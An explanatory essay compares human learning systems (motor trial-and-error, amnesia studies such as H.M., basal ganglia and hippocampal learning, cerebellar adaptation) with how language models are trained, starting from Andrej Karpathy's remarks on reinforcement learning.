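# Should the brain's separate learning systems guide how machine learning systems are designed?

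## What are the two kinds of learning, and why do AI researchers compare them?

People learn a movement, such as a basketball shot, mostly by repeating it, and an idea, such as a mathematical theorem, mostly by reading, listening and thinking. Neuroscientists link these kinds of learning to partly different systems in the brain. AI researchers are interested because large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, also go through more than one kind of training. In one kind, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well.

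In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla and OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people learn movements roughly like this but seldom learn to solve problems this way (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*; AGI is artificial general intelligence). If he is right, engineers may be relying on the wrong kind of learning for the most intellectual work they want from a model, though this doesn't necessarily follow and Karpathy did not quite say it.

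### A free throw and a theorem

A free throw is an unopposed shot from a line about 4.6 metres from the backboard. The player normally feels the movement, sees the ball in flight, and learns the result. Truong, Ruffino and colleagues (2023) separated these kinds of feedback in *Error-based and reinforcement learning in basketball free throw shooting*. They recruited sixty adults who had learned the basic technique at school or college and made about 31% of their shots. Fifteen went for a walk instead of practising, and the other forty-five took 120 shots each in about 25 minutes.

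One group of fifteen players practised normally. A player who sees the ball drop to the left of the hoop knows which way to correct and roughly how far. This is error-based learning, in which the signal gives the direction and size of the mistake. A second group of fifteen looked at the hoop, then shot with glasses blocking their vision and headphones blocking their hearing. The experimenter told them only whether the ball had gone in. This is reinforcement learning, in which the learner works out what to do from the rewards that follow its actions, without being shown the right action. The remaining fifteen players took sixty shots each way.

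The players who watched the ball improved at once but had lost the gain a week later. The hit-or-miss players were no better at the end of the session, but a week later all fifteen shot better than they had straight after practice, and as a group they were ahead of the players who had watched the ball. The mixed group improved at once and kept the improvement. Truong and colleagues also tested whether the hit-or-miss players had benefited simply from varying their shots more. They had fifteen new players, with full sight of the ball, vary their shots on purpose, sometimes aiming 20 to 30 centimetres wide. After a week, these players were still behind the hit-or-miss group.

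The sizes of these effects are rough because the groups were small and each test was only twelve shots, so one lucky basket raised a player's score by about eight percentage points.

An ordinary free throw, the stock example of learning by reward, also gives the player an error signal. The player sees both the ball's flight and whether it goes in, and Truong and colleagues suspect that the error signal then overrides the reward.

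In *The Development of Generalized Motor Program in Constant and Variable Practice Conditions*, volunteers took 105 shots a day for five days, and experienced coaches told the researchers that ordinary training involves at least that many. Practice changes the timing and force of a player's movements, which few players could put into words.

A student who reads Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number receives a statement and an argument, but no score. If the primes came to an end, multiplying them all together and adding one would give a number with a prime factor that could not be on the list. After reading this, she can state the result, rebuild the proof and perhaps use the same trick elsewhere. She may spend an hour on it, while a free throw in the experiment took about twelve seconds, including rests. But she reads the proof only once or twice and does a few exercises, rather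 than reading it five hundred times.

Ken Koedinger and his team examined 1.3 million student interactions with tutoring software, online courses and educational games, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*. The blogger meadcj (2023) reports in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* that students answered about 65% of questions correctly after lectures and readings but before any practice. According to Young (2024), each practice opportunity added about 2.5 percentage points, and students needed an average of seven opportunities to reach an 80% chance of success on one piece of knowledge. Strong students needed about four and weaker ones more than thirteen.

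Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found strong support for the result in a large, varied sample in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*. Skycak objects in *Critique of Paper* that the method leaves out whatever students learn from the initial instruction. That is a fair objection to the claim that everyone learns at the same rate, but it supports the comparison with free throws, because students may have learned much of the material by reading before anyone started counting their practice attempts.

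Comparing seven with several hundred is still rough, because a "piece of knowledge" in these data is smaller than a theorem and the students already knew a lot. But it shows why "slow" is a confusing word for deliberate learning, which takes longer per item but often needs far fewer attempts.

### Learning algorithms and their signals

A learning algorithm is a rule that determines which signal changes a system, and how, so that the system later behaves differently. *Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) demonstrates one that is small enough to follow by eye, using a simulated creature with four neurons, two for its eyes and two for its flippers. Three numbers determine how the creature swims: the strength of the connections on the same side of the body, the strength of the crossed connections, and a "drive" that sets its speed in the dark. Before each attempt, the program changes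 the three numbers slightly at random. If the creature then finds more light than before, the program shifts the numbers in the direction of that change. Over many attempts, the creature learns, without instructions for doing so, to steer towards the light.

Those three numbers are the creature's weights. A neural network's weights are the stored numbers that training changes. They are loosely comparable to the strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons. A large language model has billions of weights.

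The creature learns by reinforcement. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write the general aim of such learning as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\,\big]$$

$r_0$ is the reward for the learner's first action, $r_1$ is the reward for its second, and so on. $\gamma$ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many attempts. The formula does not include the correct action. For the players in the headphones, the reward was one for a basket and zero for a miss.

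Self-supervised learning works from data alone. The program hides part of the data, predicts it from the rest, and changes its weights $\theta$ to shrink the error:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{in}}),\,x_{\text{tar}}\big)\right]$$

For a language model, $x_{\text{in}}$ is a stretch of text, $x_{\text{tar}}$ is the next word, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far off the prediction was. The right answer is always available to correct the prediction, so in this respect the model is closer to someone who watches the ball than to someone who only hears "hit" or "miss".

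Dupoux and colleagues distinguish learning by observation from learning by action. Infants come to specialise in human faces by observation. At six months they can tell one monkey's face from another, but by nine months, after seeing mostly people, they have lost this ability. Children learn to walk through action. They roll and crawl before they wobble upright, and they don't begin by copying how adults move. Learning by observation works well with huge amounts of data, but it is poor at separating causes from correlations. Learning by action can produce new solutions, but it requires a great many tries and a well-specified reward.

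Reading a theorem doesn't fit either description well. Dupoux and colleagues mention two other modes, learning through communication and learning through imagination, which seem to describe the student with her textbook better.

Language models are also capable of in-context learning, which means they can use information in their current input without any change to their weights. For example, a model can play an invented game when its input includes the rules, but not in a new conversation without them. Karpathy compared the current input to working memory, the small store that holds information in mind for seconds, and the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago. Patel quantified the difference for one version of Llama 3, a model from Meta. Training stores about 0.07 bits in the weights for each token (a word or fragment of a word), while each token in the current input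 takes up about 320 kilobytes, a 35-million-fold difference. These figures measure storage and are little evidence of how well the model understands either kind of information.

### Learning and reasoning

Learning here means a lasting change in a system, while reasoning means using what the system already has. In-context learning is hard to classify by these definitions because its effects normally disappear when the input is gone.

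Reflection, which means reviewing an attempt or a text in words to draw a lesson for later use, can be either learning or only reasoning. A player might think back over ten missed shots, notice that they all fell short, and decide to bend her knees more. She has only reasoned if she forgets this by tomorrow, but if it changes how she shoots next week, she has learned something without taking any new shots.

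Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, argues that psychologists have somewhat neglected this second kind of learning, in which people learn by explaining things to themselves, by mental simulation, by analogy and by reasoning, without any new information from outside. Paradoxical as it sounds, Lombrozo argues, a mind can get new knowledge out of what it already holds because it has limited resources and builds its representations when it needs them. For example, a student may accept every line of Euclid's proof and still not have seen that the method works for any finite list of primes, whether or not it starts at two. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to movement, with the example of someone imagining a ball thrown at a different angle.

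The same test applies to models. A model that reviews a failed attempt and writes down a lesson can use that lesson as long as the text stays in its input. To last longer, the lesson must be saved in the model's weights or in a file that it reads next time.

### What Karpathy claimed

Karpathy made his claim while discussing animals. He pointed out that a zebra runs within minutes of birth, so a lot of what looks like learning is the brain maturing. He thought reinforcement learning was mostly for "things that are a lot more motor-like, simple tasks like throwing a hoop". He doubted that people use it much for problem solving, but immediately added, "That doesn't mean we shouldn't do that for research".

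Half an hour later, Karpathy said without qualification that humans "don't use reinforcement learning", because a person who has solved a problem reviews which parts went well, whereas the usual training of language models rewards every step of a successful attempt equally. His earlier claim, which included the word "mostly", is more careful and better to test. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes even that weaker claim, because he thinks people do use reinforcement learning on intellectual tasks.

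The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports a post in which he called reward functions unreliable, easy to game, and a poor way to teach intellectual problem solving. In the same post, he rated reinforcement learning above training a model to imitate human answers and expected its use to keep growing. Someone can believe that people rarely learn this way and still think engineers should keep using it, because how people learn doesn't determine what works in machines.

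### What "guide" can mean

Karpathy also said he was "very hesitant" to take inspiration from brains. Evolution built brains, and nobody is running evolution to build a language model. Yet a few minutes later he went through the parts of the brain and asked which ones the models still lacked. These positions are consistent only because "taking the brain as a guide" can mean several things.

Using the brain as a guide can mean finding out how one of its circuits changes its connections and building the same mechanism in software. Karpathy's hesitation applies most strongly to this approach, because a mechanism that evolved alongside everything else in an animal may be of no use outside it.

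It can also mean something looser: taking a general principle from how the brain handles a problem and applying it in whatever way suits a computer. Dupoux and colleagues do this with System M, a proposed controller that would decide when a machine should watch, act or replay old experiences. System M is so far only a blueprint. They liken its job to that of the brain's prefrontal cortex, but they borrow its design from the software that routes traffic in computer networks.

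The brain can also serve as a checklist of missing abilities. Karpathy compared the transformer, the network design behind language models, to a piece of cortex, and reinforcement learning to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. He then asked what the equivalent of the hippocampus was, the structure people need to form new memories of events. He was happy to leave out some parts, perhaps including the cerebellum. Mowshowitz complained that he would rather know which capabilities are missing than which pieces of anatomy. That seems right for an engineer, because the lack of a hippocampus matters only if it leaves the model unable to do something.

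People who agree that models need to keep learning can still disagree about how to make that happen. Karpathy wanted models to keep what they learn from one session to the next, and imagined something like sleep, in which a model would work through the day's events and distil them into its weights. Dupoux and colleagues also object that models stop learning once they are in use, and propose System M as the remedy. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes. To address the forgetting that comes with continuous training, Sutton proposes a new version of the standard algorithm for adjusting weights, which doesn't involve a sleep phase.

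## What is the evidence that the brain has separate learning systems?

Much of the evidence comes from people with brain damage who lost one kind of learning and kept another. The best known is a man whom researchers called H.M. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of each temporal lobe, including much of the hippocampus, to control his epilepsy. The seizures became far less frequent, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him.

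### A skill without a memory

H.M. kept his intelligence after his operation. *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports that his IQ was 104 shortly before the operation and 118 nine years after it. He scored only 64 on a memory scale given at the same time as the later test. While in hospital in 1966, he rang for the night nurse on three nights to ask where he was and how he had got there.

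H.M.'s working memory also survived. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) reports that he could hold a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by rehearsing it, but forgot the whole episode once his attention moved elsewhere.

Brenda Milner then gave H.M. a motor task, tracing the outline of a star with a pencil while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror. This is awkward for anyone at first. H.M. improved over ten attempts and kept the skill across three days, but at the end he had no memory of having done the task. This is a dissociation, a finding that damage impairs one kind of learning and spares another.

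Researchers later found that people with similar amnesia could learn other skills, such as reading mirror-reversed words. They came to call what H.M. had lost "declarative memory", meaning conscious knowledge of facts and events. Nondeclarative memory covers everything else, including skills, habits, simple conditioning and some emotional learning. Squire links these kinds of learning to several parts of the brain.

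The star task doesn't show that skills need no facts. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that the experimenters explained the task to H.M. afresh each time, so he could use their instructions while he drew. How he managed the task is also somewhat puzzling. In a mirror, the habitual correction goes the wrong way, and *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* cites evidence that people's unconscious adjustments still work against them after a few days of practice. The kind of learning H.M. still had should therefore have hindered him, at least at first.

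He could also still learn some facts. He could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow where he had lived for eight years, all after the operation. When shown a half-dollar coin in 1968, he named President Kennedy and knew of the assassination. But he could not describe the job he had been doing every weekday for six months. He seems to have lost the ability to learn facts quickly but kept some ability to learn them very slowly. The surgery had spared part of the tissue around his hippocampus, which may explain why this ability survived.

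### Predicting the weather from cards

H.M. was one man, and perhaps mirror drawing was easier for a damaged memory than recalling a day's events. A stronger test would add a second group of patients who can recall events but struggle to learn skills.

Barbara Knowlton and her colleagues looked for evidence of separate learning systems with the weather prediction task. On each trial, the participant sees one, two or three of four cards, guesses whether they mean sun or rain, and then learns the outcome. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* (Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex, 2022) gives the odds in the original version. One card goes with sun 75% of the time and another with rain 75% of the time, while each of the other two goes with one outcome only 57% of the time. Because no card always predicts the outcome, remembering a particular trial helps little, and the designers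 expected people to learn the odds gradually and without noticing.

In *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, Knowlton, Squire and Gluck found that amnesic patients at first learned three versions of a classification task as quickly as healthy people. In each version, both groups improved from 50% correct, the score expected from guessing, to about 65%.

Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, added people with Parkinson's disease who did not have dementia. The disease disrupts the neostriatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives most of their input. These patients failed to learn the task but remembered the session normally. The amnesic patients learned the task normally but remembered very little about the session. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* describes amnesic patients' learning as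 normal for at least the first 50 trials, but they fall behind with longer training.

This pattern is a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty between the tests doesn't explain. If predicting the weather were simply easier than remembering the session, a weakened memory would fail the harder test first, which fits the amnesic patients' results. But nobody would be expected to fail the easier test and pass the harder one, as the Parkinson's patients did.

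Milner and colleagues had used the same logic in 1968 with a patient, K.M., who had lost the front of both frontal lobes. K.M. kept sorting cards by a rule that no longer worked, but he made only one mistake when picking out 12 faces he had seen 90 seconds earlier. H.M. switched rules easily but did badly with the faces.

Knowlton and colleagues concluded that the two damaged regions support "separate and parallel learning systems". They also argued that the neostriatum matters for gradually learning associations that don't involve movement. If they were right, learning from feedback extends beyond motor skills like the free throw.

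### Could one system produce the same results?

A single system with more than one adjustable part could produce a double dissociation, although a difference in difficulty alone could not. Several psychologists have argued for a system of roughly this kind.

Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, used a model that stores every example it meets in one memory. It judges a new item by its similarity to the stored examples, which in models of this type falls with distance:

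$$s = e^{-cd}$$

Here $d$ is how different two items are, and $c$ is the sensitivity of memory. When $c$ is low, memories are blurred, so even rather different items seem alike.

As a made-up example, suppose a new picture is at distance 1 from a stored example of its own category and distance 7 from an example of the other category, and the model chooses in proportion to similarity. It picks the right category almost every time with $c=2$, and still does so about 95% of the time with a blurrier memory, $c=0.5$. But if it has to recognize which of two pictures it has stored, and the new one is at distance 1 from the stored one, its accuracy falls from 88% with $c=2$ to 62% with $c=0.5$, where guessing would give 50%. A person with a single, blurred memory system would therefore categorize well but recognize poorly, just like someone who had lost one system and kept another.

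Nosofsky and Zaki produced this blur in people by testing them after different delays, and the results closely matched earlier data from amnesic patients. They also reproduced the relation between memory and performance early and late in a task like weather prediction. I would put less weight on their model as an explanation of the Parkinson's patients' results, since those patients remembered the session but failed to predict the weather.

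Blurred memory alone cannot produce that pattern, so explaining it with a single learning system requires some other difference in these patients, such as trouble shifting attention between the cards.

Another objection is that learning in the supposedly unconscious tasks is actually conscious. Shanks and St John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed work on conditioning, invented grammars and several other tasks, and concluded that nobody had convincingly shown unconscious learning in any of them. People who cannot state a rule often know fragments of the examples they saw, and can use these to answer. Shanks and St John did accept a division between learning by remembering instances and learning by working out rules.

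People may also learn categories during the test itself. *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training* reports that people could sort new items into the right category when they believed they had already seen a set of items but had actually been shown none. An amnesic patient could do the same without remembering any training.

A weakness of the weather task is that a simple conscious rule works nearly as well as learning all the odds. Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues gave 22 young adults a version with sea animals instead of cards and slightly different odds. Someone who watched only one of the most informative animals would match the outcome on 80 trials out of 100, compared with 84 for someone who used all four perfectly. Most of the volunteers relied first on the two most informative animals. It is therefore hard to tell from a total score how a person learned.

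Experiments that try to separate the two kinds of learning in healthy people have given conflicting results. Ben Newell, David Lagnado and David Shanks reported in 2007 that a distracting memory task made people worse at learning to predict the weather from feedback, and that people accurately understood how they were judging the cards. Li, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, found that distraction hurt people who studied the cards together with their outcomes, but not people who guessed and received feedback. Cutting the training time per trial from seven seconds to three also lowered accuracy only in the group that studied the cards with their outcomes, though it reduced conscious knowledge in both groups.

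The link between the basal ganglia and learning from feedback doesn't depend on the weather task alone. In *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, Price found that healthy older adults, like Parkinson's patients, did poorly at predicting the weather, apparently because the task draws on conscious reasoning. Only the Parkinson's patients did poorly at a second task, which requires combining features in a way that is hard to put into words. In *Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease*, Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues found that people with Huntington's, which also damages the basal ganglia, were severely impaired at learning the odds but learned an invented grammar normally. Nondeclarative learning therefore seems to have separate parts.

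The evidence therefore still supports a dissociation between lasting memory for events and many skills, and a role for the basal ganglia in gradual learning from feedback. The weather task is much weaker evidence that this learning is unconscious, or that a healthy person uses only one system at a time. Squire gives an older example of the same difficulty. Monkeys with surgery like H.M.'s could learn to tell objects apart over hundreds of trials, although H.M. failed at similar tasks. The monkeys were forming habits with their basal ganglia, while people tend to try to memorise the answers.

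### Doya's three kinds of learning

In 1999 the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed dividing the brain's learning systems by the algorithm each uses. *Introduction*, a text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, summarises his proposal as a hypothesis about three brain regions.

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, specialises in supervised learning, which here means learning from errors, as a player does by watching the ball. The basal ganglia specialise in reinforcement learning. The cerebral cortex specialises in unsupervised learning, which finds regularities in sensory input without a reward or a correct answer. The self-supervised training of language models is closely related to unsupervised learning.

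Under this proposal, a free throw can involve all three regions because the player receives an error signal, a reward and a stream of sensory input. Karpathy's comparison of reinforcement learning to the basal ganglia is consistent with the proposal.

Later findings have made the divisions in Doya's scheme less clear. In 2017 Mark Wagner, Liqun Luo and colleagues found cells in the cerebellum of mice whose activity reflected an expected reward. The review *Long-term potentiation* describes more than one kind of learning within the hippocampus, where strengthening one set of synapses seems to support unsupervised memory for events and strengthening another may support learning from reward. Daniele Caligiore and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the three kinds of learning work together across the three regions. Doya's scheme remains a useful first approximation, but a brain region's learning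 algorithm can't be identified from the region alone.

### A fast learner and a slow learner

The three-part scheme gives no special place to the hippocampus, the structure at the centre of H.M.'s case. In *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex* (1995), James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued that the brain has a hippocampus as well as a neocortex because a single network cannot both learn new facts immediately and keep a well-organised store of old ones.

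A very small network is enough to show the problem. It estimates whether a bird can fly, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, by adding up the weights of whichever inputs are on. After each lesson it changes its weights by a standard rule:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(t - w\cdot x)\,x$$

$x$ is the list of inputs, $w$ the list of weights, $t$ the right answer, and $\eta$ the step size. The network has inputs for "bird", "robin" and "penguin". It has already learned that robins fly, with weights of 0.5 each for "bird" and "robin" that add up to 1.

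The network hasn't been trained on penguins, so its estimate for one is 0.5, from the "bird" weight alone. If it then gets one large lesson, with $\eta=0.5$, that penguins don't fly, the rule lowers the weights for "bird" and "penguin" by 0.25 each. The estimate for penguins is now correctly 0, but the estimate for robins has dropped from 1 to 0.75, although the lesson wasn't about robins. A similar lesson about ostriches would lower the robin estimate again. In large networks this kind of damage can wipe out old abilities, which is why researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

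Learning a new item $x$ damages what the network has learned about an old item $x'$ in proportion to their overlap, $x\cdot x'$. Without the shared "bird" input there would be no damage, but the network would also be unable to generalize from familiar birds to a new one. Alternating small training steps on robins and penguins solves the problem, but more slowly. The weights settle at one third for "bird", two thirds for "robin" and minus one third for "penguin", which gives the right answer for both. McClelland and colleagues found the same trade-off in a larger network. Training it on penguins alone was quick but damaged what it had learned about other animals. Mixing penguins with the other animals did little harm but was slow.

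According to complementary learning systems theory, the brain divides learning between the hippocampus and the cortex. The hippocampus stores an event quickly, using patterns of active cells that overlap very little even when two events are similar. It later reactivates the pattern repeatedly, and the cortex learns a little more about the event each time. These replays are spread among other experiences and memories, so the cortex can fit the new material in without overwriting the old. After enough replays, the cortex can support the memory without the hippocampus. This gradual process is called consolidation.

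H.M.'s older memories fit this account. He was as good as healthy people of his age at recognising the faces of people who became famous before his operation, but very poor at recognising those who became famous afterwards. Early reports estimated that his memory loss reached back about three years before surgery. Squire describes two other patients, one whose loss reached back a few months and another whose loss reached back four years. The losses affected the most recent memories, which had had the least time to consolidate.

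Researchers disagree about whether memories of personal events ever become independent of the hippocampus. In his seventies, H.M. could not describe a single event from a particular time and place, even from childhood. Squire is cautious about this result because scans by then showed new damage elsewhere in H.M.'s brain, and because two other patients with very severe amnesia could still recall distant events in detail.

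Sleep may help because it gives the brain time to replay memories without new experiences coming in. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported in 1994 that cells in a rat's hippocampus that fired together while it explored tended to fire together again when it slept. This shows that replay happens, but not that it moves memories into the cortex.

Sleep may also help with skills. *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep's Function on Memory and Cognition* describes experiments in which Matthew Walker and colleagues had people type a short sequence of keys as fast as they could, then tested them again later. People improved more after sleeping than after staying awake. Timothy Rickard and colleagues later disputed the gain, arguing that tiredness during practice and the method of averaging scores had exaggerated it. H.M. kept a new skill across several days with most of his hippocampus gone, so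 replay from the hippocampus may not explain everything sleep does.

### Learning from one experience

The hippocampus can fill its role only if its synapses can change after a single event. In the standard account of synaptic change, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949, a connection grows stronger when two neurons are repeatedly active together. Most experiments have found that the neurons must be active within milliseconds of each other. These requirements make change after a single event hard to explain.

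Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* describes a faster kind of learning that Jeffrey Magee's team came across while recording from the hippocampus of rodents running on a circular track. Some cells there, called place cells, fire when the animal is at a particular spot. The team saw cells begin firing at a spot after a single plateau potential, a long electrical surge in the branches where a neuron receives signals. When the researchers triggered a plateau themselves at a given spot, the cell afterwards fired there 99.5% of the time.

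*Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity* (2025) reviews this mechanism, which is named for the seconds over which behaviour unfolds. A plateau can strengthen synapses that were active six to eight seconds before or after it. Researchers suspect that recently active synapses carry a chemical tag for a few seconds, and that the plateau strengthens the tagged ones. This would partly solve the credit assignment problem, since synapses not involved in the experience would stay unchanged. According to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, plateaus occur, for example, when an animal explores somewhere new.

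This is good evidence that the hippocampus can learn quickly, as the theory of complementary systems requires. But learning a place is much simpler for a cell than forming a memory of an afternoon is for the brain. Quanta Magazine also reports that Daniel Dombeck, who studies the same cells, has found the mechanism in only some of them. There are signs of it in the cortex too, so fast learning may not be limited to the hippocampus.

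### How many systems are there?

The cortex makes the brain's learning systems even harder to count. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice while the animals learned a movement. Neuroscience News' *Synapses Use Multiple Learning Rules to Encode New Information* reports that they found different rules in different branches of the same neuron. Synapses on the upper branches grew stronger when their neighbours were active at the same time, while those on the lower branches grew stronger when they were active as the neuron itself fired. When the researchers blocked the neuron from firing, strengthening diminished on the lower branches but not on the upper ones.

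The number of learning systems depends on whether one counts brain regions, learning signals or synaptic rules. Doya counts three regions. Adding the hippocampus makes four, and adding the amygdala, which Squire includes for emotional learning, makes five. Counting signals gives a different answer, because reward seems to affect learning in the hippocampus and cerebellum as well as in the basal ganglia. Counting synaptic rules gives at least two within a single neuron of the motor cortex. However, *Long-term potentiation* describes the same type of synaptic change serving different purposes in different circuits.

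For a comparison with machine learning, it is most useful to count signals and their effects on later behaviour, because these define a learning algorithm. A synaptic rule is more like one component of an algorithm. The two rules that Wright and colleagues found could be parts of one method for learning a movement, or they could do separate jobs. The researchers are now trying to find out what a neuron gains from having both, according to UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*.

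## How does the brain learn a movement by trial and error?

A basketball player gets several learning signals from every shot, so it is hard to know which of them changed her next shot. Neuroscientists often use a simpler task, in which a volunteer reaches towards a target with her hand hidden from view while a cursor on a screen shows where the hand is going. After some ordinary practice, the computer rotates the cursor's path by, say, 30 degrees to the left. If she reaches straight at the target, the cursor misses on the left, so she has to reach 30 degrees to the right to hit it.

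Experimenters can show a participant the cursor's whole path, show only where it ended up, or hide it and report only a hit or a miss. They can also explain what the computer is doing. By varying the task in these ways, they have found that people can learn the same reach through gradual unconscious correction, through reward, or by deliberately aiming to one side.

### Correcting an error

Suppose the volunteer can see the cursor. Over a series of attempts her reaches shift to the right without her having to think about it, which researchers call adaptation. *Automatic, But Not Autonomous* and *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* both model it with a rule of this kind:

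$$x_{n+1} = A\,x_n + B\,(30 - x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is how many degrees she has shifted her reach by attempt $n$, and $30 - x_n$ is the remaining error. $B$ is the share of the error she corrects after each attempt, and $A$ is the share of her earlier learning she keeps.

For example, if $B = 0.2$ and $A = 0.98$, and she misses by 30 degrees on her first attempt, she shifts her reach by a fifth of that, or 6 degrees. Her second attempt misses by 24 degrees. She keeps 98% of the first shift, about 5.9 degrees, and adds a fifth of the new error, 4.8 degrees, for a total shift of 10.7 degrees. The shift levels off near 27.3 degrees, where she learns about half a degree on each attempt and forgets the same amount.

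*Residual errors in visuomotor adaptation persist despite extended motor preparation periods* explains that real people also stop a few degrees short. The same paper describes an experiment in which Vaswani and colleagues let people adapt, then fixed the cursor so that it showed the same small error wherever they reached. The formula predicts that people would then drift part of the way back, but they began to explore other directions, and some of their corrections were larger than the rotation.

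If the computer removes the rotation after the volunteer has adapted, her next reach should miss by about 27 degrees in the opposite direction. People make such errors, called aftereffects, even when they know the rotation is gone, so aftereffects are a useful test of whether someone has adapted or has only been aiming differently.

### What the cerebellum contributes

People with damage to the cerebellum adapt poorly. David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed the classic explanation of how a healthy cerebellum learns, and Masao Ito later found experimental support for it. The explanation starts from the unusual wiring of the cerebellum's Purkinje cells.

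Each Purkinje cell receives more than a hundred thousand weak inputs through parallel fibres, which carry information about the situation, such as the position of the arm and the movement under way. The cell also receives one very strong input from a climbing fibre, which in this theory is active when a movement goes wrong. The climbing fibre's activity changes the synapses of the parallel fibres that were active at about the same time. Marr expected those synapses to strengthen, while Albus expected them to weaken. In 1982 Ito's group found that they weaken.

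When the cursor goes too far left in the rotation task, the climbing fibres for that kind of error become active. They weaken the inputs to Purkinje cells that were active during the reach. Purkinje cells inhibit the cells they connect to, so a Purkinje cell with weaker input inhibits them less, and the next reach to the same target goes a little further right. A reach to a very different target uses different inputs, so it changes little. This is close to the rule in the earlier robins and penguins example, where each weight changed in proportion to the error and only if its input was on.

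The details are in doubt because in 2011 Martijn Schonewille and colleagues reported that mutant mice whose synapses could not weaken in this way still learned several motor tasks normally. Other changes in the cerebellum probably contribute to this learning. The broader idea, that the cerebellum learns from a separate error signal, doesn't depend on this one kind of synaptic change.

Many researchers think the cerebellum contains a forward model, which predicts what a person will see and feel as a result of a movement. *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors* describes adaptation as the updating of this model. On this account, the cerebellum learns from the gap between where the volunteer expected the cursor to go and where it went. This gap normally equals the distance by which she missed, because she aims at the target and expects to hit it. The two differ only if she deliberately aims somewhere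 else.

### Aiming to one side on purpose

Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, put the two errors in conflict using a 45-degree rotation. They let people miss badly twice, then explained the rotation and told them to aim at a neighbouring target, 45 degrees in the opposite direction. This worked at once, but as people carried on, the cursor drifted away from the proper target towards the neighbouring one. All the participants found this frustrating, and none understood what kind of error they were making.

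The formula explains this if its error is the gap between aim and outcome. In the 30-degree version, a volunteer who aims 30 degrees to the right of the target hits it on her first attempt. But the cursor has gone 30 degrees to the left of where she aimed, so she still adapts by 6 degrees. Her next reach goes 36 degrees to the right and misses by 6 degrees, and the one after misses by 10.7.

Mazzoni and Krakauer checked that this was adaptation by telling people to drop the strategy and aim straight at the target with the rotation still on. The cursor missed by only 19 degrees instead of 45. People who had never used a strategy adapted at about the same rate early on.

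Jordan Taylor and Richard Ivry, in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* (2011), found that people can make the strategy work again with more practice. Performance began to improve after about 100 attempts, and the cursor eventually hit the target again. Presumably people learned to aim less far to the side. In the 30-degree example, someone who has adapted by 27.3 degrees needs to aim only 2.7 degrees away from the target.

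Most people in such experiments get no advice about strategy, so researchers long assumed that they simply adapted. In *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014) had sixty volunteers make 320 reaches with a 45-degree rotation that nobody had explained. Before each reach, they asked half the volunteers which number they were aiming at on a ring of 63 landmarks around the target. Subtracting this aim from the hand's actual direction gives an estimate of how far each person had adapted.

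People soon started aiming away from the target. Their first aims varied widely. They changed aim on about 60% of attempts early in the session and about 40% near the end, more often after a miss than after a hit. Adaptation grew more steadily, reaching about 34 degrees by the end in people who saw the cursor throughout and 26 degrees in people who saw only where it finished. Deliberate aiming made up most of the remaining correction.

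The thirty volunteers who saw no landmarks probably aimed to the side too, so people probably didn't need the landmarks to get the idea. Taylor and colleagues tested these volunteers by hiding the cursor and telling them to aim straight at the target. Their aftereffects averaged 22 or 32 degrees, depending on what they had seen of the cursor. Some adaptation would have faded in the short break before this test, but perhaps only 5 degrees, too little to explain the whole gap from 45. The estimates are much rougher for any one person, because a volunteer's aftereffect was only weakly related to the adaptation calculated by subtraction.

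Researchers still disagree about how quickly adaptation happens. It took many attempts in this experiment, but Ruttle, 't Hart and Henriques (2021), in *Implicit motor learning within three trials*, measured unconscious changes after every attempt and found that they were close to their limit after one to three attempts. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* reports that adaptation still levelled off when people practised for five days in a row.

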